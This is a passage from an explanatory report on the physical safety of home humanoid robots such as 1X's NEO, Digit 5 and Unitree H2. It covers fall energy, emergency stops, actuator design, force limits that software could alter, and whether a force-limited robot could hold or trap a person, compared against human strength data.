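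Many humanoids weigh far more than 30 kilograms. Neura Robotics' 4NE1 weighs 80 kilograms. Agility's new warehouse humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. The table's figures are rough because they assume that every robot has its centre of mass at 0.9 metres.

| Robot | Mass | Energy released in a fall | Multiple of the chest's 1.6 J |
|---|---|---|---|
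| 1X's NEO | 30 kg | 265 J | 170 |
| Average humanoid in the IEEE study group's report | 66 kg | 580 J | 360 |
| Neura's 4NE1 | 80 kg | 710 J | 440 |
| Agility's Digit 5 | 129 kg | 1,140 J | 710 |

Only part of this energy would reach a person. The robot might land partly on the floor or a sofa, and it would hit a standing person before it had finished falling. Suppose the 30-kilogram robot is a uniform pole 1.8 metres tall that pivots at its feet. By the time its top reaches the head of a child one metre tall, it has released about 118 joules. That is more than the 50 to 100 joules that cracked skulls in the cadaver drop tests, although the child's head could recoil and padding would soften the blow. A baby on the floor would be in more danger, because the top of the pole would arrive at 7.3 metres per second, five times NEO's walking speed, and the baby could not recoil.

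No realistic design could bring such a fall within the contact limits. The robot would have to weigh less than 200 grams to release only 1.6 joules from that height. Even an ideal foam that pushed back with a constant 280 newtons would have to compress by more than 90 centimetres to absorb 265 joules. Manufacturers can still try to make falls rare, keep people out of the way, and soften the impact enough to avoid serious injury.

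### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

Pressing the emergency stop on a fixed robot arm cuts the power and closes the brakes, so the arm stays where it is. Safety engineers call an immediate power cut a Category 0 stop. In a Category 1 stop, the machine comes to a controlled halt before losing power.

A walking robot needs power to balance, but standard safety methods treat a machine without power as safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". Brakes do not solve it. Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid may be unstable even with every joint locked, much as a statue might topple if it stood on one foot.

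Ding's team at Siemens built a small work area for a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out how much of the stopping process engineers could certify. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone stepping through, guarded the open side. When something broke the beams, a safety controller sent the robot a radio command to stop and stand still. Engineers have established methods for calculating how often such sensors and controllers fail. The team cites a Siemens reference design in which the controller stage has about five dangerous failures per billion hours. The team could not give a failure rate for the robot's response, because it depends on balancing software that runs on an ordinary computer.

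An external safety controller that Agility Robotics added to an earlier Digit introduced a new danger. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a Category 1 stop, but it still kept the robots behind barriers.

Force limits could make falls more likely if makers applied them to the legs. A robot that trips has to take a quick, strong step to stay upright, and weaker legs leave it fewer ways to recover. That step can also be dangerous, since the robot may swing an arm or put a foot where somebody is standing. Prather and Keller raise the same concern about the extra movements a humanoid may need to stop.

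### Stopping upright, or falling better

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to bring a Unitree G1 to a stand whatever it was doing when the stop command came. In simulations that started the robot in positions and at speeds taken from recordings of human movement, it stopped upright in 96.4% of 179,650 cases. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and dropped at higher speeds.

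A household robot would rarely have to stop from such awkward positions, so it should fall less often than the simulated robot did. But 3.6% is still a high failure rate for an emergency stop, and the simulation did not include people who might bump into the robot or grab its arm.

The controller also estimates whether an upright stop is still possible. If not, it lets the robot go down with its joints gently resisting, because a failed attempt to stay up can end worse than a controlled fall. When it predicted that the robot could stop upright, it was right 99.78% of the time. It reached that accuracy by erring toward letting the robot go down. If the error rates that Long and colleagues report all come from the same trials, the controller wrongly ruled out an upright stop in about a third of the cases where one was possible. An unnecessary fall does little harm in an empty laboratory, but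 next to a toddler it could cause the injury that the emergency stop was supposed to prevent.

Other researchers try to make the fall gentler. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a controller that takes over once the robot can no longer avoid falling. According to Long and colleagues, its predictor gives more than 400 milliseconds of warning, enough for a robot to rearrange its limbs but barely enough for a person to react. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the controller cut the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with the robot's usual controller. However, it learned to protect the robot, and in some falls the robot rotates and extends an arm to shield its head and hands. That arm could hit a bystander.

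Wang and colleagues tested real falls with their 42-kilogram humanoid by tripping it, making it slip and cutting its power. The robot was severely damaged after one or two hard falls without padding, but with pads that stiffen on impact it took more than 30 in a row without visible damage.

They also measured the pressure the robot put on its surroundings. When they pushed it over, the pads reduced the peak pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals (about 7,200 newtons per square centimetre). That is about 30 times DGUV's impact limit for the breastbone, though a body would give way more than a floor and so receive less pressure. In a fairer comparison, where the robot's arm struck a punching bag, the pads reduced the peak from 1,940 to 800 newtons per square centimetre, which is still more than twice the highest limit for the chest. A test on a crash dummy would be needed to show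 how badly a falling robot would injure someone.

Neura has designed 4NE1 to fall in a smaller space. Neura's founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by Mint, that if a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. This is sensible, since a robot that folds up at its own feet endangers a much smaller area than one that topples at full length. But Reger gave no test results, and a child clinging to the robot's leg would be right where it collapses.

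### Sitting down, keeping away and using wheels

In Agility's newest approach to preventing accidents, Digit 5 detects people and can move aside, stop or sit down when they come close (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as somebody comes round a corner. A separate safety controller triggers these responses.

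Sitting makes a robot harder to topple and brings its weight closer to the floor, but a heavy robot can still fall with a lot of energy. With its centre of mass lowered to half a metre, Digit 5 can still release about 630 joules, more than twice as much as a 30-kilogram robot falling from standing. Sitting also helps only if the robot notices the person in time. Agility built Digit 5 for warehouses and factories, and the company expects home use to require far more advanced safety technology and stronger evidence that it works.

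Keeping people at a distance is even less practical at home. Prather and Keller give the example of a safety zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. For a humanoid of average height, 163 centimetres, the zone would cover more than 8 square metres, the size of a small bedroom, and nobody could pass the robot in a hallway without entering the zone.

A wheeled base removes much of the risk of falling, because the robot can stand without power. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in the base of its robots to keep the center of mass low. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Wall Street Journal that the robot "will not fall".

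That is too strong a promise for a home, but a low centre of mass does make a robot harder to tip over. A robot whose base extends 25 centimetres from its centre topples at a tilt of about 16 degrees if its centre of mass is 90 centimetres high, but at about 40 degrees if it is 30 centimetres high. Holding a heavy load at arm's length would reduce the tilt it can withstand, and the robot could still roll off the top of a staircase. Most wheeled robots also can't climb stairs, which matters to a family that wants laundry carried up to the bedroom.

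For a robot that has to walk, low weight is the most dependable way to reduce the harm from falls. Halving the robot's weight halves the energy of every fall, including unforeseen ones. This protection does not depend on a camera detecting a child or on software controlling how the robot falls.

### Sharp objects

A knife is dangerous even in a weak robot's hand. Control Design reports that Nelson Shea wanted robots holding knives to be guarded for this reason. The pressure limits come from tests with a rounded plunger, so they apply to fairly blunt surfaces. If a blade with a contact area of 0.01 square centimetres presses with only 10 newtons, the pressure is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, which exceeds the highest impact limit for the fingers, 600 newtons per square centimetre.

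A blade also cuts as it slides, and the contact limits do not account for that movement. A sharp edge can break the skin before the person has time to pull away, so pain does not provide the usual early warning. Any robot that can slice a tomato can also cut a finger, so weakening the arm further would not help much.

The tests on pigs' feet are a better starting point, because a maker could use them to set a lower speed for each class of object. But this would again depend on software, which would have to recognise what the robot was holding, including a glass that had just broken in its hand.

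### Hot and heavy objects

Force and pressure limits do not protect anyone from heat. A robot can scald a child by tipping over a cup of tea, which takes almost no force.

Force limiting can contribute to a spill. An arm that stops abruptly when it touches someone may slop hot water out of a pan, and an arm that yields to a push may tilt the pan. The safest response to contact therefore depends on the load. Stopping is nearly always right for a fixed cobot with an empty gripper, but it may be better for a humanoid carrying a full pan to keep the pan level and move away slowly.

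Grippers raise a similar conflict. Prather and Keller quote an ISO technical report that calls for robots to be designed not to drop their load when the power fails. A gripper that stays closed without power would keep hold of the pan, but also of a finger caught against the handle, so it would need a manual release.

A dropped object can exceed the energy allowed at the chest after a short fall. A full mug weighing 350 grams reaches 1.7 joules after falling half a metre. A one-kilogram jar falling from a shelf 1.5 metres up reaches about 15 joules, and an 8-kilogram load dropped from one metre reaches 78. People drop things too, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a robot never does. A fairer standard would be that it drops things on people less often than a careful adult doing the same chore. A low payload limits the damage because the robot cannot lift heavy objects, such as televisions,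 in the first place.

Carrying something with a robot is riskier, because the person depends on the robot's grip. If a robot carrying the upper end of a wardrobe stops or lets go halfway down the stairs, the person below suddenly has to hold the whole weight. Here, too, a stop that would protect a worker beside a fixed arm could injure someone.

### Stairs, water and appliances

A 30-kilogram robot at the top of a 2.7-metre flight of stairs has about 800 joules more potential energy than it has at the bottom, three times what it releases by toppling on a level floor. Wang and colleagues' padded robot survived tumbling down a long staircase, but they did not measure what it would have done to a person further down.

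People can fall too. A nudge that is harmless away from stairs could make an unsteady person fall down them, and most of the energy that injured the person would come from their own weight. A maker would need to keep the robot's contact forces especially low near stairs, or have the robot wait until the person has passed.

Water and household appliances can be dangerous even if the robot never touches anyone. The robot might leave a floor wet, run a bath too hot, or turn on a hob under an empty pan. Turning a tap or knob takes only a few newtons. The most reliable safeguards are often in the appliance, such as a mixer valve that caps the water temperature or a hob that switches itself off. They work no matter who turns the knob, and a family could install them before the robot arrives.

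### Accident and intent

The remedies described so far are meant to prevent accidents. ISO 13482, for example, requires makers to minimise instability caused by a failure or by reasonably foreseeable misuse. This means misuse by people, such as a child climbing on the robot. The standard was not written for a robot that is itself trying to cause harm.

Reliability calculations usually assume that failures happen by chance. If a machine has two independent power switches, for example, the chance that both will fail in the same hour is tiny. But that calculation is little help in assessing the risk from an intruder who has taken control of the software and can choose the worst moment to act. An intruder could rewrite the software that makes a robot sit down when someone approaches so that it keeps the robot standing. Likewise, a rule against handling knives works only as long as the robot follows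 it.

Mala Bhargava, a technology columnist for Mint, separates the danger of accidents from the dangers of hacking and of a capable robot carrying out an instruction in a way nobody planned. Sárosi found that researchers have paid less attention to cybersecurity than to physical safety.

Bhargava wants every home robot to have a physical off switch that works without Wi-Fi or the cloud, even if the robot isn't responding to commands. She describes a humanoid at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing that lost its remote connection, collapsed on its back and kept thrashing. Staff had to pin it down to turn it off.

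Accidents and deliberate harm call for different kinds of off switch. If a legged robot has an ordinary fault, its own software should stay in control long enough to stop it safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) argues that an emergency stop must hand over to a controller that keeps the robot balanced. If the software is the threat, the switch should cut power to the motors at once, even though the robot may fall on someone. A separate safety controller that the main software cannot alter would ease this conflict, but it would have to balance the robot by itself. A robot on a stable wheeled base avoids most of the conflict, because its owner can cut the power in either case and it will stay upright.

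## How are home humanoids built to be gentle, and which of their limits are physical?

Makers of home humanoids use light moving parts, joints that give way and padded covers to try to soften collisions. Most of these features do little to limit how hard the robot can push once it is touching someone. That force depends on the strength of its motors and on the electronics and software that control them.

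In *Tendons, Not Gears*, an interview by jfrick, 1X's founder and chief executive Bernt Børnich calls safe contact with people "a hardware problem", which is why 1X began with the motors. He is largely right about collisions, but hardware does much less to limit a steady push.

### Gears and reflected inertia

Most electric motors turn fast but with little torque, or turning force. One newton-metre of torque is the effect of a 1-newton push at the end of a one-metre lever. Gears trade speed for torque. With a gear ratio of 100:1, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint receives up to 100 times the motor's torque.

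Anything that suddenly stops the joint also has to stop the rotor, the spinning part of the motor. Reflected inertia is the rotor's resistance to a change in its motion, as felt at the joint:

I_reflected = G² × I_rotor

- G, the gear ratio
- I_rotor, the rotor's own moment of inertia, in kilogram-square metres

The gear ratio is squared because the rotor spins G times faster than the joint, and its kinetic energy depends on the square of its speed. If a small rotor with an inertia of 0.00005 kilogram-square metres drives a half-metre arm through a 10:1 gear, it adds the equivalent of 20 grams at the hand. With a 100:1 gear, it adds 2 kilograms.

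Eric Jang, who worked at 1X, illustrates the effect in *Motor Physics*. A 3-kilogram wheel with a radius of 40 centimetres turns at 5 radians per second, a little less than one turn per second. A lever on the wheel hits a fixed block, and the wheel stops abruptly. It loses 3 joules of energy, which Jang compares to the energy of a 6-kilogram dog trotting into someone.

He then replaces the wheel with two 1.5-kilogram wheels of the same radius. One turns at the original speed and hits the block. The other represents a motor driving the first through a 10:1 gear, so it spins ten times faster. The slow wheel has 1.5 joules of energy and the fast one has 150. With a 100:1 gear, the fast wheel has 15,000 joules, about as much as a baseball travelling at 1,000 miles per hour. The lever moves at the same speed in every case, so an onlooker could not tell which machine was dangerous.

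The arithmetic is correct, but the example exaggerates the effect in real motors because the two wheels are the same size. A motor with a high gear ratio can be much smaller, since the gears supply most of the torque.

Ben Katz (2026), in *Electric motor scaling laws and inertia in robot actuators*, compares motors that deliver the same torque at the joint and waste the same power as heat. If the gears have no mass or friction, then:

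I_reflected ∝ τ² / P

Here τ is the torque at the joint and P is the power lost as heat. The gear ratio cancels out. For example, a motor of half the diameter has an eighth of the rotor inertia, but it needs a gear ratio of about 2.8:1 to match the larger motor's torque. Reflected inertia scales with the square of the gear ratio, so this gearing multiplies it by about eight, back to the larger motor's level. Katz also checked the rule against a manufacturer's catalogue. He found that reflected inertia varied by a factor of only about 1.5, leaving out the shortest motors, although the gear ratios and motor masses varied roughly a hundredfold.

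By this rule, the fast wheel in Jang's 10:1 example would need only a hundredth of the inertia. It would have 1.5 joules of energy instead of 150, and the two wheels together would have 3 joules, the same as the original wheel.

Katz's comparison is also idealised, because the smaller motor must shed the same heat through less surface, and real gears add weight and friction. 1X points out that a high gear ratio multiplies friction as well as inertia, which makes a joint hard for a person to push back. A low ratio can therefore make a robot gentler even where it does not reduce reflected inertia.

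1X's *A Gearless Future* estimates that an 80:1 gear ratio could make a humanoid's leg move as if it had a 24-kilogram weight on its foot, compared with 0.5 kilograms for 1X's own system. It does not give the torque or heat of the motors it compared. Katz's analysis suggests that if these were equal, the gear ratio alone could not explain a 48-fold difference.

Reflected inertia also matters less in the shortest, hardest impacts. In the German Aerospace Center's tests, impacts on a dummy's head ended before the load reached the robot's joints, so the motors had little time to add to the force. They have more time in softer, longer collisions, such as those with the chest.

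Under Katz's formula, a joint with half the torque has a quarter of the reflected inertia for the same heat, so a weaker robot can also hit more softly. A maker that halves the inertia but keeps the torque has to accept twice the heat or find a better motor.

### Tendons, springs, clutches and covers

A tendon drive moves a joint by pulling on a cord, so the motor can sit away from the joint. According to 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026), the motors for NEO's fingers are in its forearms and drive the hands through gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1, whereas 100:1 and 200:1 are common in other robot hands. Placing the motors in the forearms keeps the fingers light, and the low gear ratios let them fold when something hits them. 1X filmed the hands giving way when somebody slapped them, struck them with a hammer or caught them in a closing drawer.

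The low friction also lets 1X work out the torque at a joint from measurements at the motor, without a separate torque sensor. That helps the robot detect contact, but its software still has to respond to it.

NEO's light tendon drive reduces the force of a blow, but in a steady push a tendon passes on whatever pull the motor applies, unless it snaps. The tendons are unlikely to act as a safety fuse, because 1X rates its drives for 2 million cycles at their nominal load and 100,000 cycles at three times that load. Some reports overstate what the tendons do. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, for example, states that they limit how much force the robot can accidentally exert.

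A person can push a backdrivable limb away when the motor is off or the controller lets the joint yield. This could help someone trapped under the arm of a robot that has lost power. But if the motor is pushing, the person has to overcome its torque, and low friction lets more of that torque reach the robot's hand. 1X lists NEO's backdrivability as 95% without explaining how it measures this.

An elastic joint has a spring between the motor and the limb. In a short impact, the spring bends before the rotor's full inertia reaches the person, but in a steady push it winds up until it passes on the motor's full torque. A wound-up spring can also release its energy suddenly and throw the limb faster than the motor could drive it.

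A slipping clutch is the only one of these parts that reliably limits a steady push. Its two plates slide past each other when the torque exceeds a set value, whatever the software commands. But the maker has to set that value high enough for the arm's heaviest job, because if the clutch slips while the robot is holding a pan of boiling water, the robot may drop it.

| Part | Effect in an impact | Effect in a steady push |
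|---|---|---|
| Light tendon drive with low gearing | Reduces the moving mass | None on the maximum force |
| Backdrivable joint | Lets the limb give way | Helps only if the motor is off or yielding |
| Elastic joint | Delays the effect of the rotor's inertia | Passes on the full torque once wound up |
| Slipping clutch | Disconnects the rotor above the set torque | Limits the torque |
| Soft cover | Absorbs some energy and spreads the load | Lowers the pressure but not the force |

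### How strong is NEO?

1X publishes enough figures to compare NEO's strength with the contact limits. The table uses the 140-newton limit for lasting pressure on the chest. For the wrist, it assumes the robot pushes with a part of the hand 10 centimetres from the joint.

| NEO's published figure | Force | Multiple of the 140 N chest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Own weight, 30 kg | 290 N | 2.1 |
| Lift, 70 kg | 690 N | 4.9 |
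| Carry, 25 kg | 245 N | 1.8 |
| Payload of one arm, 8 kg | 80 N | 0.6 |
| Fingertip, 45 N | 45 N | 0.3 |
| Wrist torque, 17.75 Nm | 180 N | 1.3 |

A single fingertip pressing with 45 newtons stays below even the face's force limit of 65 newtons. But if that force is applied over one square centimetre, the pressure exceeds the limit of 30 newtons per square centimetre that Behrens and Pliske propose for the face. If four fingers could each press that hard at once, their combined force would be 180 newtons, above the 140 allowed on a trapped hand.

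A robot's arm can exert more force than its low listed payload suggests. NEO can lift 70 kilograms, although the listed payload of each arm is only 8. Presumably it holds a heavy load close to its body, with its arms hanging, and lifts with its legs. Each arm would then bear about 340 newtons, more than four times its listed payload.

Posture also affects how hard the robot can push. For a given shoulder torque, halving the distance from the shoulder to the hand doubles the force, as long as the other joints can support it. The arm's own weight adds to a downward push. Suppose NEO's arm weighs 3 kilograms, with its centre of mass halfway along. A shoulder strong enough to hold 8 kilograms at full stretch could press down with about 110 newtons, and with more if the elbow were bent.

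NEO's lifting figure is 2.8 times its carrying figure, so 1X may be listing a brief peak for lifting and a nominal load for carrying. If the arm payload is also a nominal load, an arm might briefly exert 240 newtons at full stretch. 1X does not give the posture or duration for each load, so a buyer cannot tell from the published figures.

*A Gearless Future* also promotes NEO as able to "even surpass human strength". That strength may be useful for moving furniture, but it conflicts with the aim of building a robot that a person can overpower.

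### Other robots for the home

Figure emphasises the outside of the robot. Figure 03 has foam where it might pinch someone, soft textiles instead of hard machined surfaces, and 9% less mass than Figure 02. Its fingertip sensors can detect a force equal to the weight of 3 grams. But its actuators can move twice as fast as before, which Figure promotes mainly for picking and placing items. At the same mass, an arm moving twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy.

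Figure's announcement doesn't give the robot's maximum contact force, weight or payload. nextpit's *Figure 03* lists a weight of about 60 kilograms and a payload of up to 20 kilograms. Lifting 20 kilograms takes about 200 newtons of force.

The Chinese company Unitree says its H2 robot weighs about 70 kilograms and its strongest arm joint produces 120 newton-metres of torque. The upper arm and forearm together measure 69 centimetres, so if the shoulder can produce that torque, a straight arm could push with about 170 newtons at the wrist. If the arm bent so that the wrist was half as far from the shoulder, it could push with about 350 newtons. Unitree lists the arm's payload as about 7 kilograms in normal use and 15 at its peak.

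Unitree tells users to keep people at a safe distance from the H2 because of its "extremely powerful power". It also sells dual-arm versions, including one on a wheeled base, with the same maximum arm torque and payload as the H2, so choosing wheels instead of legs does not make the arms weaker.

Unitree's smaller R1 has much weaker arms. The supplier igus lists a maximum load of 2 kilograms, or about 20 newtons, though Unitree notes that the limit varies greatly with how far the arm extends. Unitree still warns of the R1's "immense power output" and requires users to keep their distance at all times.

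Memo, from the American company Sunday, has arms on a wheeled base. Sunday describes Memo's hardware as powerful but sets "hard limits" on the robot's speed in software, and trains it to do most tasks at half a person's natural pace. The arms yield when someone pushes them, and the robot stays upright if it loses power. Sunday attributes the yielding to "compliant control", so the yielding also depends at least partly on software. The robot catalogue humanoid.guide lists Memo at 77 kilograms, more than twice NEO's weight, with a strength of 6 kilograms.

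Tesla has not yet published specifications for the Optimus that customers would receive. In September 2026, Teslarati's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 shows off a cleaner, factory-ready design* described images from Tesla's phone app because the company had not officially shown the new version. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk now aims to deliver the robot to customers in late 2027. For earlier versions, the vendor blog Robozaps lists a weight of 57 kilograms and a payload of 20 kilograms.

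| Robot | Weight | Listed payload | Force to hold that payload | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | 30 kg | 8 kg per arm | 80 N | Low gearing, tendons, soft body |
| Figure 03 | about 60 kg | 20 kg | 200 N | Foam and textiles |
| Optimus, earlier versions | 57 kg | 20 kg | 200 N | Unpublished for the new version |
| Unitree H2 | about 70 kg | 7 kg, or 15 kg at peak | 70–150 N | Warning to keep people away |
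| Memo | 77 kg | 6 kg | 60 N | Software speed limits, yielding arms |

These payloads are not all comparable, since some are for one arm and others are probably for the whole robot. Even so, a robot's weight is a poor guide to the strength of its arms, as Memo is the heaviest robot in the table and has the lowest listed payload.

### Why a useful robot can exceed the limits

A walking robot's legs have to hold it up, which for NEO takes 290 newtons when it stands and about 540 when it carries 25 kilograms. During part of each step, one leg takes the whole load. A leg limited to pushing with 140 newtons could support only 14 kilograms, including the robot's own weight.

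The legs also need spare strength for climbing stairs and recovering from a stumble. If a 70-kilogram robot stands on one bent leg with its knee 25 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, the knee must produce about 170 newton-metres. Unitree lists a maximum of 360 newton-metres for the H2's leg joints, roughly twice that amount.

The R1 shows that a humanoid can have strong legs without strong arms. A maker could therefore build a robot that walks well but has arms too weak to exceed the contact limits, though those arms could do little.

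If a 3-kilogram arm can exert at most 140 newtons with the hand at half its full reach, the same motor torque gives only 70 newtons at full reach. Holding up the arm itself takes about 15 newtons, which leaves 55 for the payload, or about 5.6 kilograms. That would be enough for dishes and most laundry, but not for a heavy shopping bag.

Meeting the face limit of 65 newtons in the same way would cut the payload to about 1.8 kilograms, less than a full two-litre bottle. Springs that balance the arm's weight could raise the payload to 3.3 kilograms. Even this arm would exceed the limit in some postures, such as when the elbow is almost straight.

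Some chores require more force than a general-purpose robot can safely apply to a person. A clutch limits force in the same way whether the robot is lifting a shopping bag or pressing on someone's face, so the robot needs sensors and control to apply different limits in different situations. Motors and clutches can still cap the force if the control fails.

### Which limits could software change?

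Motor size is the hardest limit to change. A software update could not raise the force at the hand much, because a motor's magnets and windings can produce only so much force for a given area of rotor surface. Katz, replying to a reader, puts the usual maximum at 10 to 20 pounds per square inch, or about 7 to 14 newtons per square centimetre. At that limit, a rotor 4 centimetres across and 2 centimetres long could produce about 3.5 to 7 newton-metres of torque. With a 15:1 gear and a 60-centimetre arm, that gives roughly 90 to 170 newtons at the hand.

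Heat limits sustained torque to a lower level, but a motor takes time to overheat. Its heat output rises with the square of its torque, so three times the torque produces nine times the heat. By Katz's figures for cooling in still air, a motor with 200 square centimetres of surface could shed about 12 to 24 watts when 60 degrees hotter than the room. Nine times as much heat would warm a 300-gram motor by very roughly one degree per second. The robot could therefore push with three times the force it can sustain for long enough to hurt someone before the motor burned out.

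Clutches and mechanical fuses, such as pins that break under too much load, act much faster. Someone would have to open the robot to tighten or replace them.

A fuse in the battery supply is a poor way to limit how hard a robot can push. A stalled motor does no mechanical work, so it can push hard while drawing little power from the battery. For example, a current of 20 amps through a winding with a resistance of 0.1 ohms uses 40 watts. A 48-volt battery can supply that with less than 1 amp, so a fuse large enough to let the robot walk would not blow.

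Limiting the current in the motor itself works better, because torque is roughly proportional to that current. The limit belongs in the drive, the circuit that feeds the motor. Changing a limit set by a fixed component on the circuit board requires opening the robot and soldering, but the robot's main computer may be able to rewrite a limit stored as a number in the drive's memory.

Safety-rated firmware is more flexible because it could allow full strength for lifting a shopping bag and much less beside a person. It runs on a separate controller that checks force and speed and can stop the robot. The maker can make the firmware hard to alter by having it accept only updates with a valid digital signature, or only those delivered by cable. But anyone who obtained the signing key or found a flaw in the update process might still be able to alter it.

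The learned software that chooses the robot's movements is the part that changes most often. Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, reports that 1X expects NEO's abilities to grow with every software update, and Unitree lists over-the-air updates for the H2. A model trained to move gently could move less safely after an update, even if no one intended that.

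| Layer | How someone could change it | Could a remote update or intruder change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Motor size and heat | Replace the motor or its cooling | No, though software can ignore a temperature warning |
| Clutches and mechanical fuses | Open the robot and adjust or replace them | No |
| Drive current limit, fixed by a component | Modify the circuit board | No |
| Drive current limit, stored in memory | Rewrite a setting | Yes, unless the drive blocks remote changes |
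| Safety-rated firmware | Install new firmware | Possibly, depending on its update protections |
| Learned software | Install a new model | Yes |

An intruder could also command the robot through remote control, without changing any software. 1X lets owners pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports concern that someone could hack a household robot even if the company vets its operators. A force limit in the drives would still apply if an intruder stole a login, unless that login also allowed changes to the drive settings. A limit that exists only in the learned software would fail, because a remote pilot replaces that software's decisions.

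A maker's claims would be much easier to judge if it published two maximum forces for each part of the robot: the force with every control working, and the force the hardware allows in the robot's strongest posture if all the software limits fail. 1X, Figure, Unitree and Sunday give neither on their product pages. The second figure matters more for ensuring that a person can overpower the robot, because an intruder or a misbehaving robot would not have to stay within the first.

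## Could a force-limited robot hold, pin or shut in a person?

A 30-kilogram robot that stays within every contact limit could still hold a small child, and it could shut almost anyone in a room without touching them. If it came to rest on a frail person, it could trap them even with its motors off. It would have much more trouble holding or pinning a healthy adult who has room to move, because a light robot that pushes hard will slip or topple.

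Whether a person can get free depends on a balance of forces. They have to push or pull harder than the robot can resist, and keep it up until they are clear. A robot standing on an open floor can push steadily with no more than the smallest of three forces:

F_robot = min( F_motors, μ × m × g, m × g × d / H )

- F_motors, the force that its motors can produce at the point of contact
- μ, the coefficient of friction, which is the sideways force its feet can resist before slipping, as a share of its weight
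- m, the robot's mass, and g, the acceleration due to gravity
- d, the horizontal distance from the rear edge of its feet to its centre of mass
- H, the height at which it pushes

While the controls work, power-and-force limiting (PFL) adds another limit on the robot's force, such as 140 newtons for sustained pressure on the chest. That limit is unrelated to how hard a person can push back.

### How hard can people push and pull?

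Most healthy adults can overcome 140 newtons. In *Isometric Pull-Push Strengths in Workspace*, Das and Wang measured a maximum pull of 400 newtons for men. For women, the maximum was 222 newtons seated and 244 standing. These are best cases, since people pulled hardest at full reach above the shoulder, and somebody trying to escape can't choose their position. *Pulling strength, muscular fatigue, and prediction of maximum endurance time* reports average maximum pulls of 304 newtons for men and 279 for women. After a tiring pulling task, the participants' maximum pull dropped by more than a fifth. A robot's motors don't tire in this way, though they may overheat.

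The largest body of data on adult strength is on grip. *International norms for adult handgrip strength* (Tomkinson, Lang and colleagues, 2024) combined measurements of 2.4 million adults from 69 countries and regions. The table converts some of its results to newtons.

| Group | Median grip | Grip that 95% of the group can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 30–34 | 490 N | 340 N |
| Women aged 30–34 | 290 N | 190 N |
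| Men aged 75–79 | 340 N | 200 N |
| Women aged 75–79 | 220 N | 120 N |
| Men aged 85–89 | 290 N | 160 N |
| Women aged 85–89 | 180 N | 90 N |

These figures probably overstate older people's ability to free themselves. Tomkinson and colleagues suspect their samples were healthier than the general population, and pushing a robot away also takes leg strength, which seems to decline faster than grip. Men in their late sixties have about 19% less grip strength than men in their early thirties. But *A Qualitative Review of Balance and Strength Performance in Healthy Older Adults* describes a study in which men with an average age of 67 had 45% less maximal strength than men of 27. Another study found similar losses in older women's knee muscles.

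If pulling strength fell by 45%, the averages of 304 and 279 newtons would drop to about 170 and 150. Those figures are barely above the permitted 140 newtons, and they apply to people well below 75. Many people over 75 probably could not overcome a robot pushing with that force.

Disability can reduce strength even more. *Specific anthropometric and strength data for people with dexterity disability* (Feeney, 2002) reports tests of more than 300 disabled people in Britain. Non-disabled people were two to three times as strong in every hand test. If the same ratio held for pulling, a disabled woman might pull with a force of 90 to 140 newtons.

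Small children are weaker still. In *A Study of the Strength Capabilities of Children Ages Two Through Six*, Brown, Buchanan and Mandel (1973) tested 556 children, including at least 50 boys and 50 girls of each age. The children pushed and pulled a lever however they liked, with a row of coloured lights to encourage them to try harder. Two-year-old girls pushed with an average of 48 newtons and two-year-old boys with 62. Three-year-olds averaged 74 to 81 newtons when pushing and about 121 when pulling, and about 95% of them pushed with less than 131 newtons. The youngest children were the weakest, while some older children exceeded the range of the instruments.

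Brown and colleagues were most interested in the strongest children because they wanted to know how hard a child might pull a toy apart, but a robot maker would need to design for the weakest. Because existing data are sparse, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is funding a University of Michigan study of about 1,000 children, from infants to five-year-olds. The study measures how hard children push and pull with both hands and feet, which would help in setting a release force on a robot.

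The contact limits do little to protect a toddler from being held in a robot's grip. If a robot's hand closes on a forearm from two sides with the 160 newtons that the limits allow, and the friction coefficient is 0.5 on each side, the hand can resist a pull of about 160 newtons. That is well above the average pulling strength of three-year-olds, though an average adult could pull free.

The robot could also pick the child up. A three-year-old weighs roughly 15 kilograms, so each hand would have to support about 75 newtons. 1X says NEO can carry 25 kilograms. Lowering the contact limits enough to prevent the robot from lifting a child would also stop it from carrying much shopping.

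### How hard can a standing robot push?

A 30-kilogram robot weighs 294 newtons. Rubber soles on a dry floor typically have a friction coefficient of about 0.5 to 0.7, so the robot's feet would slip once it pushed sideways with roughly 150 to 200 newtons, however strong its motors were. On a wet or polished floor, they would slip at a lower force.

Balance often limits a robot's push to less than friction does. When a robot pushes a person, the person's body pushes back and tends to tip the robot over backwards. If the robot's centre of mass is 12 centimetres in front of its heels and it pushes at a height of 1.2 metres, it starts to tip at about 30 newtons. If it places one foot well behind it and leans forward, its centre of mass might be 60 centimetres in front of its rear heel. It could then push with about 180 newtons at a height of one metre, close to the limit set by friction.

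In *Bioinspired Postural Controllers for a Locked-Ankle Exoskeleton Targeting Complete SCI Users*, an exoskeleton and its standing wearer could withstand a steady forward push of 75 newtons with one balance controller but only 14 with another. The difference came from the control method, so a software update might also let a humanoid push harder without falling. The robot still couldn't push past the friction limit unless it found something to brace against.

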